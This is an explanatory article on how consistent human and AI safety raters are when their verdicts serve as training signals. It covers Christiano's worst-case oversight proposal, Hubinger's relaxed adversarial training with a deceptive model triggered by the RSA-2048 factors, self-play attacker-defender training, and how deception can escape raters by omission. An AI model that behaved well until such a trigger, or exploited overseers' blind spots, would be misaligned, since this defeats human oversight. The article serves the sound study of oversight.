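# Consistency and noise in human and AI safety verdicts used as a training signal

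## What is a safety verdict, and how is it used in training?

A safety verdict is a judgment of whether an AI system's output, or its behaviour on some input, is acceptable. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect these verdicts to measure how often a model misbehaves and to train it to misbehave less. A rater gives the verdicts, and can be a person, a person working with an AI assistant, or a second language model, which researchers call a judge. The overseer is the rater whose verdict defines what counts as unacceptable in training.

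Training teaches a model to give answers its overseer accepts, and these are safe only to the extent that the overseer's verdicts are correct. If two overseers disagree about the same answer, or one overseer judges it differently from week to week, the model has no single target to learn.

### Why ask an overseer at all?

A few lines of code can check that a chess program never makes an illegal move, but nobody knows how to write the same check for deceiving a user or helping with a crime. Daniel Ziegler, whose team at the safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to catch injuries in fiction, wanted a similarly fuzzy task. He argued in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that realistic oversight involves people and questions about the real world that no proof or program can settle. Human oversight is also expensive, so researchers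 can't use it as often as they could run an automatic check.

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed training a model never to produce anything its overseer would call catastrophically bad. He was concerned with the worst case, because a powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails badly, even if its average record is good. One remedy is verification, a mathematical proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and Christiano thought the lack of one looked at first like an unfixable obstacle. Under his proposal, the overseer only has to recognise a catastrophe on sight, so no one has to define it.

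Christiano hoped to rely on an overseer significantly smarter than the model. He expected to get one by amplification, which builds a more capable reasoner out of a weaker one, for instance by letting a person consult many copies of an AI assistant. Even then, the overseer might need a way to learn what the model knows about its own output. This problem is called "informed oversight", and he did not claim to have solved it.

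Christiano also limited what the overseer must catch to malign failures, in which the system stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. These happen when the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly; its behaviour may be erratic, or may serve an outside attacker who exploits the weakness. He admitted that the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search hard for the plan that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search turns an innocent error into capable action against the person's real wishes.

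Under this division, the published training methods described below mostly target benign failures. They teach models to resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful help. Evidence from that work applies to Christiano's plan only by analogy. It also probably makes the plan look better than it is, because a rater can more easily tell whether an answer explains how to make a poison than whether a competent system is pursuing a hidden goal.

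### Acceptability in symbols

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, took up the proposal and started from Christiano's two conditions on the word "acceptable". First, people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard training problem much harder. The conditions are in tension because a stricter notion of acceptability protects people better but is harder to train for. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting. Hubinger lists non-deception and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) among the things acceptability might require.

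Even after many tests without a failure, a model may still fail in deployment. Suppose it behaves acceptably at all n steps of training and then runs for m steps in deployment under exactly the same conditions. Hubinger starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and gets a probability of m / (m + n + 1) for at least one unacceptable act in deployment. After a million acceptable training steps, that probability is about one half for a million steps of deployment and about 1% for ten thousand. Both figures assume that the overseer missed no unacceptable acts during training.

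Hence the adversary, a person or model that searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, so that training can penalise it for them. Some inputs are out of the adversary's reach. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. The adversary cannot write that input, but it can describe it, and Christiano's relaxed version of the search accepts a description of a situation in place of a concrete prompt. Hubinger writes M for the model, Amp(M) for its amplified version and α for the described situation. The procedure is then short:

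- Adv(M) = α, where α is Amp(M)'s answer when asked for a situation in which M is likely to act unacceptably.
- C(M, α) = 1 if Amp(M) judges that M acts unacceptably in α, and 0 if not.
- The penalty on M is C(M, Adv(M)).

Hubinger prefers a version that gives more weight to likelier situations. In this version, the penalty is the probability that situation α comes up in deployment times the probability that M acts unacceptably given α. If Amp(M) estimates that α comes up in one conversation out of 1,000 and that M would act unacceptably in half of those, the penalty is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

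The amplified model supplies the search, the verdict and the odds. Since Amp(M) contains M, a bad model may produce a bad overseer. Hubinger therefore wants humans inside the amplification, at least at the beginning, and suggests using an older version of the model that people already trust as the overseer. He assumes, without arguing for it at length, that acceptability is a "bright enough line" for a model to learn which side an action falls on. Researchers can test this assumption on the people and models that give verdicts today.

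### Once around the loop

Training systems of the last two years give the scheme a concrete, if humbler, form. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one language model play both attacker and defender. A round goes like this:

1. The attacker takes a seed request, say for a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it to hide the malice. The defender reads the new prompt and produces an output.
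2. A classifier or reward model gives three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into rewards. The defender gains for a harmless answer and loses for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses for the reverse. The attacker's score on each count is the opposite. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates the model.
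4. The attacker searches for prompts that beat the updated defender, and the next round begins.

Some seeds are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. Without them, the defender could win by refusing everything. The verdict on the prompt therefore matters as much as the verdict on the answer. If the classifier labels a harmless prompt as harmful, training rewards the defender for refusing it.

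The overseer, who gives the verdicts in step 2, could be a person, a person whose AI assistant points out risks, or an AI judge. Only an AI judge is cheap enough to rule on every answer in a long training run, but human verdicts still matter because researchers check judges against human ratings, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) stresses. Any inconsistency in those ratings therefore affects the check.

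Verdicts also come in different forms. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety verifier's labels become a reward of 1 or 0. The judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) scores each answer from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance with a forbidden request, and that one score sets the rewards of both attacker and defender. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) attaches a written specification to each category of prompt, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity. A written specification narrows the overseer's judgment, but something still has to decide whether a given answer breaks the rule. The judge in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares two answers and picks one instead of scoring them, which helps where scores for single answers are hard to calibrate.

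Liu and colleagues report that their loop cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% on models that had already been through ordinary safety training. They also prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own play, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero. The proof relies on the defender always being able to refuse and on the assumption that a refusal scores zero. Their theorem defines any score of zero or more as safe. But the score comes from a reward model, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the reward model gives it zero or more.

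### Ways of being wrong

A false pass is an unacceptable output that a rater judges acceptable. A false alarm is an acceptable output that a rater judges unacceptable. These names avoid some confusion, because the standard terms depend on which result counts as positive. Many training papers call a false pass a false positive because they treat approval as the positive result. In the AXRP interview, the classifier is meant to detect injuries, so the same mistake is called a false negative. The false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that the rater passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the rater flags. Youden's index combines the two rates into one number, 1 minus their sum.

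Errors also differ in whether a model can learn them. A random error does not depend on any feature of the output beyond whether it is truly acceptable, as when a rater hits the wrong key one time in fifty. A systematic error is correlated with some feature of the input or output. If a rater passes dangerous chemistry whenever the answer opens with a warning, a model in training can learn that adding a warning gets such answers approved.

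All this assumes that a true answer exists. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgments, which have a true answer even if nobody can check it, from evaluative ones, which don't. Safety verdicts are often evaluative. For example, whether a thriller describes a bomb in too much detail is not a matter of fact, unlike whether a recipe for an explosive works. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* splits the variation in human ratings into lapses of attention, real differences in how people interpret the task, and the effect of forcing someone to pick one option when they find several reasonable. Of these, only lapses of attention are errors in the everyday sense.

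AI researchers mostly ignore noise in human labels and treat one set of labels as the truth. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, found that this noise affects benchmark results even when the questions are trivial. Their raters judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, and noise in the labels changed ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent.

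### Bias and three kinds of noise

The term "noise audit" comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula that combines them: mean squared error = bias² + noise². Suppose an answer deserves a 2 on a five-point scale of harm and three raters give it 2, 3 and 4. Their errors are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so bias² is 1. The variance of the errors, noise², is 2/3. The mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or 5/3, which is the sum of the two.

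Noise can be divided into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness, as when one rater flags 5% of outputs and another flags 1%. Pattern noise is a difference in what raters are strict about. One rater may flag medical advice and pass questions about weapons while another does the opposite, and both can still flag the same number of outputs. Occasion noise is variation within a single rater, who might pass an answer on Monday and flag the same answer on Friday. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

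Kejriwal and colleagues show how to find these kinds of noise in yes-or-no verdicts. They use a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where 1 means a flag and 0 means a pass. The average of a row is that rater's level, and the spread of the row averages is the level noise. Disagreement within a column that differences in strictness cannot explain points to pattern noise. Detecting occasion noise requires raters to judge the same item twice.

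A few harsh or lenient raters may not be the main source of noise in safety verdicts. The best large dataset on the question comes from a distant field, grant review. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement and the application under review accounted for 24.1%, while the model left 55.2% unexplained. Scoring a research proposal from 1 to 7 differs from flagging a dangerous answer, so these percentages will not transfer to safety verdicts, but they are a reason to doubt that replacing the strictest and most lenient raters would fix much.

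Hesselberg and colleagues grant that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers with different expertise catch different faults. But they argue that too much disagreement makes a training signal useless, even when there is a good reason for it. They compare the signal to a thermometer, which is still useful if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C.

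Developers could reduce noise by having a machine give all the verdicts. Sibony says in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that an algorithm has no moods and gives the same judgment until someone changes it, but he warns that it may bring in bias. (A language model may be less consistent, since its answers can vary from run to run.) In training, the risk of bias matters more than the gain in consistency. If twenty raters have twenty different blind spots, these are pattern noise across the group, and averaging over many raters removes much of it. If a developer replaces the group with a single judge, that judge's blind spot becomes a systematic error that the model is exposed to at every training step.

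### Measuring agreement when failures are rare

The obvious measure of steadiness is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. For rare failures it is nearly useless. Take 1,000 outputs and two raters who each flag 20 of them, with 10 flags in common:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 |

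Raters A and B agree on 980 of 1,000 outputs, or 98%. But B could have matched A just as often by passing every output without reading any, because A passed 980 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by luck if each kept their own rate of flagging but flagged at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each rater flags 2% and passes 98%, so p_e = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Then κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the rater who passes everything gets 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and here it is also about 0.49.

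The lower number is the better measure for training, because flagged outputs teach the model what to avoid, and rater B agrees with only half of rater A's flags. Teaching the two raters to be equally strict would not help, because they already flag equally often. Their level noise is therefore zero, and all of their disagreement is about which outputs to flag.

Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of outputs in the batch that are truly unacceptable. Suppose two raters each pass 10% of unacceptable outputs and flag 1% of acceptable ones, and make their errors independently. On a batch where half the outputs are unacceptable, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.80. On a batch where 1% are unacceptable, raw agreement rises to 98% but kappa falls to 0.42, even though the raters' error rates are the same. Kappa measured on a test set with many harmful answers is therefore a poor guide to agreement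 on ordinary traffic, where failures are rare. In the 1% batch, each rater flags about 19 outputs per 1,000, of which nine are real failures and ten are false alarms.

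## How often do raters disagree about what is unsafe?

Two people who check an AI output against one specific rule usually agree well beyond chance. Both trained professionals and the public agree much less when asked simply how harmful an output is. Language models used as judges also disagree with one another. In the widest comparison below, they disagree most about outputs that contain nothing overtly harmful.

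### Human raters

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how opinions are distributed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more per item, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the US. In the other part, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe.

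The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These raters still disagreed a great deal, so carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement.

In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The sample was meant to be about half unsafe. If the experts flagged exactly half, the crowd majority flagged 24%, kappa was about 0.32, and the crowd passed 60% of what the experts flagged. A developer would count those as false passes if it treats the experts as the overseer, or as false alarms by the experts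 if it trusts the crowd.

Demographic background explains only a little of the disagreement. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and asked how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater from the youngest generation compared with one from the oldest. Agreement among women was only 1.04 times as high as agreement between women and everyone else. Some narrower groups agreed more among themselves (the ratio was 1.39 for Black raters of Generation Z), but most of the disagreement must be between people of similar background. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a second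 analysis of the DICES conversations, found that the effect of background depends on how harmful the conversation is.

Agreement is much better in some recent projects. Annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked each response against one named violation. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators answered yes-or-no questions about whether a change of context should change a safety decision. The task in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) was deliberately harder, because its prompts came from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier.

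| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guarding with Judgment* | 7,732 yes-or-no checks | 90% | κ from 0.79 to 0.81 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses, one named violation each | 89% | κ = 0.76 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 225 borderline prompts, harmful or not | not given | κ = 0.55 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 images, harm on a five-point scale | not given | 0.24 |

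Raters agree less when the question leaves more to their judgment. This comparison is rough, though, because the two lowest agreement figures come from material that researchers chose because it was contentious. Rastogi and colleagues favored images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

The size of a disagreement also matters. On the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents*, most disagreements were a single step on a four-point scale. Raters in *AgentBoundary* (2026), who scored the risk of actions that AI agents took with software tools, matched exactly in 91.5% of comparisons. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised that only to 91.7%, so when these raters disagreed, they were nearly always more than one point apart.

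### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree more than the public does. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI.

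The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Across the eight factors, the correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The pooled correlation was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or from chance. Pooled alpha was 0.147.

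Interviews afterwards showed that each psychiatrist had a consistent approach:

- Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if not.
- Expert B asked whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe but cold reply that made someone close the chat was a failure.
- Expert C looked for cultural context, and wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

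These approaches led to different ratings for boundaries. Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Expert A thought a reply's boundaries were good enough if it suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Neither expert had misread the instructions. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because one expert would have had to give up a defensible view of good practice.

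Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they don't disagree about which responses are better. The low figures for harm need similar caution. Expert C's average severity score was 4.73 out of 5, and scores bunched near one end of a scale vary little, which lowers alpha for the same reason that rare failures lower kappa.

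The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. The interviews are stronger evidence. They show that raters' professional standards can conflict even when the instructions are careful, and the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries match what they said in the interviews.

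### Model raters

Language models also disagree about what is unsafe, though less than the psychiatrists did. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same family. The researchers estimate that a new team of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. The estimate relies on earlier findings that people disagree about safety more than models do.

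The 10 to 20% figure is raw disagreement, so the kappa it implies depends on how many samples the models flagged. Kappa would be between 0.6 and 0.8 if each model flagged half the samples, and between about 0.38 and 0.69 if each flagged a fifth. The models were fairly old and mostly small (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Qwen models), so current judges may agree more.

Other studies have found similar levels of agreement with different judges. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of automated safety judges was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' verdicts on individual conversations were only moderately correlated. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, however, the judges showed broadly the same trends when results were averaged over many samples. A developer comparing the safety of two models can therefore tolerate a good deal of disagreement.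 Disagreement matters more in training, because each verdict changes the model.

### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators. First, a rater may fail to do the task properly, for example by clicking the wrong button when tired. Second, an unclear rule can have two sensible readings. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote some. Third, people who understand a rule may still hold different values or, like the psychiatrists, work within different professional frameworks. Quality control is the remedy for slips, and redrafting is the remedy for unclear rules, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts.

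Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's private rules from the labels alone, using what they call an annotator policy model:

1. A language model reads the dataset and lists words and phrases that bear on safety. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
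2. Software marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only that a text mentions ammunition, and leave open whether it should.
3. For each rater, a simple model learns to predict the labels from the concepts. One version learns rules of the form "flag the text if it contains A and B, or C and D". It assumes that a text is safe until some rule fires.
4. The researchers compare two raters by listing the rules that appear in one model and not in the other.

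One test of the method used two artificial raters. "Alice" was GPT-4o told to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" was GPT-4o told to treat drugs as safe. The rules found only for Alice were all about drugs and those found only for Bob were all about weapons, which is consistent with their instructions.

Real raters are harder to model. On BeaverTails, the policy models predicted the labels of the five language models with 71 to 83% accuracy. Their error rate of 17 to 29% is at least as large as the 10 to 20% disagreement they are meant to explain. A rule found this way is a useful hypothesis, but someone still has to check it against the texts. The researchers did some of this checking by editing texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had identified as the reason for a verdict. In most cases, the rater's new verdict matched the model's prediction.

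Applying the method to the 350 DICES conversations revealed examples of all three causes. Some raters had flagged conversations because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had judged such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and steered the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

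Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate unclear rules from different values. A developer could settle the Everest case by adding a sentence to the instructions, but would first have to decide whether a chatbot has a duty to correct people.

### What averaging removes

Developers usually deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote or an average, which works very well against slips. If five raters each slip independently on 10% of outputs, their majority verdict is wrong less than 1% of the time.

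When a rule is unclear, adding raters makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more correct. Suppose 60% of possible raters think the rule allows friendly follow-up questions on harmful topics, and 40% think it forbids them. By majority vote, a panel of five will pass such a reply 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 will pass it 98% of the time. If the author of the rule meant to forbid these questions, the larger panel will be wrong 98% of the time. The same problem arises when many raters share a misunderstanding, such as judging the whole conversation when the task was to judge the last reply.

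Averaging scores from raters with different values can produce a standard that none of them holds. When Expert A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, although one thinks the response is adequate and the other thinks it lacks something essential. Subtracting each rater's usual score would correct for Expert C's strictness, but when a rater gives 92% of responses the same score, the adjusted scores contain almost no information. A majority vote avoids the compromise by adopting the larger group's view, so the verdict depends on which raters the developer chose. For most demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found some conversations that the group considered unsafe, for reasons of its own, but the overall majority did not. The largest groups in the panel had the rules closest to the majority's.

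One alternative is to flag any output that at least one group would flag, which Oesterling and colleagues suggest as a way to make safety policies more inclusive. This would catch more real failures but also cause more false alarms. If ten groups each independently flag 5% of acceptable outputs, together they flag about 40% of them.

### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement as a defect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text-labelling tasks in general, found more disagreement on ambiguous texts than on clear ones, which would not happen if disagreement came only from random slips. The study used two people's labels to sort texts into clear and ambiguous, then compared language models with a third person who had labelled the same texts. The models agreed with that person much less often on the ambiguous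 texts, and also disagreed more with one another. A split between two people thus predicts disagreement among raters who have never seen their labels, which suggests that the difficulty is in the text or the instructions.

Jafari and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before rating, keeping the ratings separate by framework, and treating wide disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review or a more cautious system. If the ratings are averaged into a single score, whoever trains the model can't see which frameworks the experts used or how much they disagreed.

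A model in training must eventually produce one answer, and a reward that records disagreement among raters must still be reduced to a number. Labels can be useful even when raters often disagree. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* reached a kappa of only 0.55, yet replacing the dataset's original labels with their combined verdicts slightly improved the resulting classifier. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The case for keeping disagreement visible is strongest before training, when someone can still rewrite the rule or decide whose standard applies.

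### Do raters agree about the worst failures?

Christiano's proposal needs an overseer only for catastrophic behaviour. If raters disagree mainly about mild cases, most of the disagreement described above would have little effect on the proposal.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest comparison of this kind. The researchers took 50 prompts about regulated fields and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or choosing whom to hire, and 39 about violence, crime and similar subjects from AIRBench-2024, a public safety benchmark. They used GPT-4o-Mini to expand the first group to 300 by changing names, places and other cultural details, and expanded the second to 56 by hand. GPT-4o-Mini then answered all of the prompts. Six judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether each answer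 was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, included an explanation, contained warnings, and took cultural cues into account.

The judges agreed 92.0% of the time on whether the English answers about violence were safe, with an alpha of 0.60. They agreed 73.8% of the time on the advice answers, where alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. One judge, Claude-Haiku-4.5, flagged most of the advice on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it, while the others mostly passed it. A single dissenter can produce such figures. If five judges pass everything and a sixth flags three quarters of the answers, pairs of judges agree 75% of the time, but alpha is about −0.14. The judges disagree about whether an AI may advise on such matters at all, and a majority vote would discard the dissenting judge's rule.

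The researchers also tested whether each judge agreed with itself when the meaning stayed the same. They translated every prompt and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had GPT-4o-Mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, for instance more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion first. For the rewritten answers, the judges' verdicts on safety came out as follows:

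| Judge | Raw agreement with itself | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command-A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 is more consistent than Command-A by alpha, but less consistent by raw agreement. Command-A gave the same verdict to nearly every answer, so its raw agreement was almost perfect, but its few exceptions rarely carried over to other versions of the same answer. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave both verdicts often and usually kept its verdict when the wording changed.

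Translation also changed some verdicts. GPT-4o-Mini gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in every language, so its alpha could not be calculated. On violence, where verdicts varied more, each judge's alpha across languages ranged from 0.37 for Command-A to 0.80 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Agreement between judges on violence also fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, while raw agreement stayed near 90%. In one case, Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged a Hindi translation for lacking warnings after passing the English original, which lacked them too.

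Judges agree more about violence than about financial or legal advice, perhaps partly because the violence task was easy. GPT-4o-Mini refused most of those requests, and judges recognise a refusal almost unanimously (alpha was 0.90 in English). It is much easier to agree that a refusal is safe than to agree about a detailed answer that might help someone commit a crime. The study also has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

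The psychiatrists showed the opposite pattern on severity. Across all conditions, they disagreed most about the most severe cases and least about the moderate ones. Their scores differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention-deficit disorder. The average deviation was 0.598 points for suicide and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder, a statistically significant but small gap of about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

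These results may be explained by agreement depending on how obvious the harm is from the text rather than how serious it is. Instructions for a violent crime are serious and easy to recognise. A reply to a suicidal person can be just as serious, but whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Two datasets are too few to establish this explanation, and they differ in other ways. If it is true, limiting the overseer to catastrophes would help only with those that are obvious from the text.

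A related question is whether raters can at least tell serious harm from slight harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, split this into two abilities. Let S be a rater's score from 0 to 4, and let U = 1 if trained raters following written guidelines call the item unsafe. A rater orders severity well if a higher score means a higher chance of real harm:

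P(U = 1 | S = s₁) ≥ P(U = 1 | S = s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂

A rater separates harmful from harmless items well if the harmful ones tend to get higher scores:

P(S ≥ s | U = 1) ≥ P(S ≥ s | U = 0)

A rater's scores can separate safe items from unsafe ones but give little information about how unsafe an item is. This happens when the items scored 0 are nearly always safe, but the items scored 3 are no more likely to be unsafe than those scored 1.

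Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in the image ratings that Rastogi and colleagues collected. Latinx and East Asian raters separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups, but their higher scores tracked the guidelines less closely. When they used the crowd's collective judgment as the standard instead of the trained raters, however, Black raters came lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's overall judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, and that the written guidelines covered those harms better.

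As a training signal, a yes-or-no verdict should therefore be more consistent across raters than a graded score. Methods such as OpenAI's, which penalise unsafe outputs according to severity, rely on how raters rank severity, where the groups differed more. The finding may not apply to verdicts about catastrophes, because the study used the ordinary line between safe and unsafe images.

### Deception and other abstract failures

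Worst-case proposals mainly concern behaviour such as deceiving an overseer, which is more abstract than violence or bad advice. The closest evidence on whether raters agree about such behaviour is in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The three researchers trained chatbots to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to drink or smoke, or agreement with their politics. They then rated 150 responses from 1 to 5 for how far each gave in to the user. Alpha was 0.807 between each rater and the average of the other two, and 0.786 between a model judge and the same averages.

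This is a good result for a fairly subtle kind of failure, and it suggests that a clear definition matters more than a concrete subject. But the conditions favoured high agreement. The raters had designed the study and shared its definitions, and they had chosen responses that ranged widely in severity, which tends to raise alpha.

Flattery and encouragement are also visible in the text, whereas deception depends on what the model knew and was trying to do. None of these studies asked raters to judge that. Two raters may both believe a plausible but false account of a model's reasons, and they would then agree perfectly while both wrongly passing the answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied omissions, which are a mild version of this problem. When they read through Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdicts, they found it was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out, and a deceptive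 answer may be wrong only in what it leaves out.

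## Does the same rater give the same verdict later?

People who label text often contradict their own earlier labels. In one experiment on offensive language, raters changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks, nearly as often as two different people disagreed. A model judge's verdicts can change much more when the provider updates the model, although those of one judge built for safety verdicts barely changed.

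### Asking people twice

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported such a check. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), very few members of annotation teams said they measured this kind of agreement. The teams judged quality mainly by agreement between people.

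Abercrombie and colleagues paid online workers in the US to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then asked them to label the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. When the task was to mark texts as offensive or not, they repeated their earlier label 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. Across all four tasks, even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. An earlier study of hate speech, with a similar gap between rounds, had found that people repeated 74.5% of their labels.

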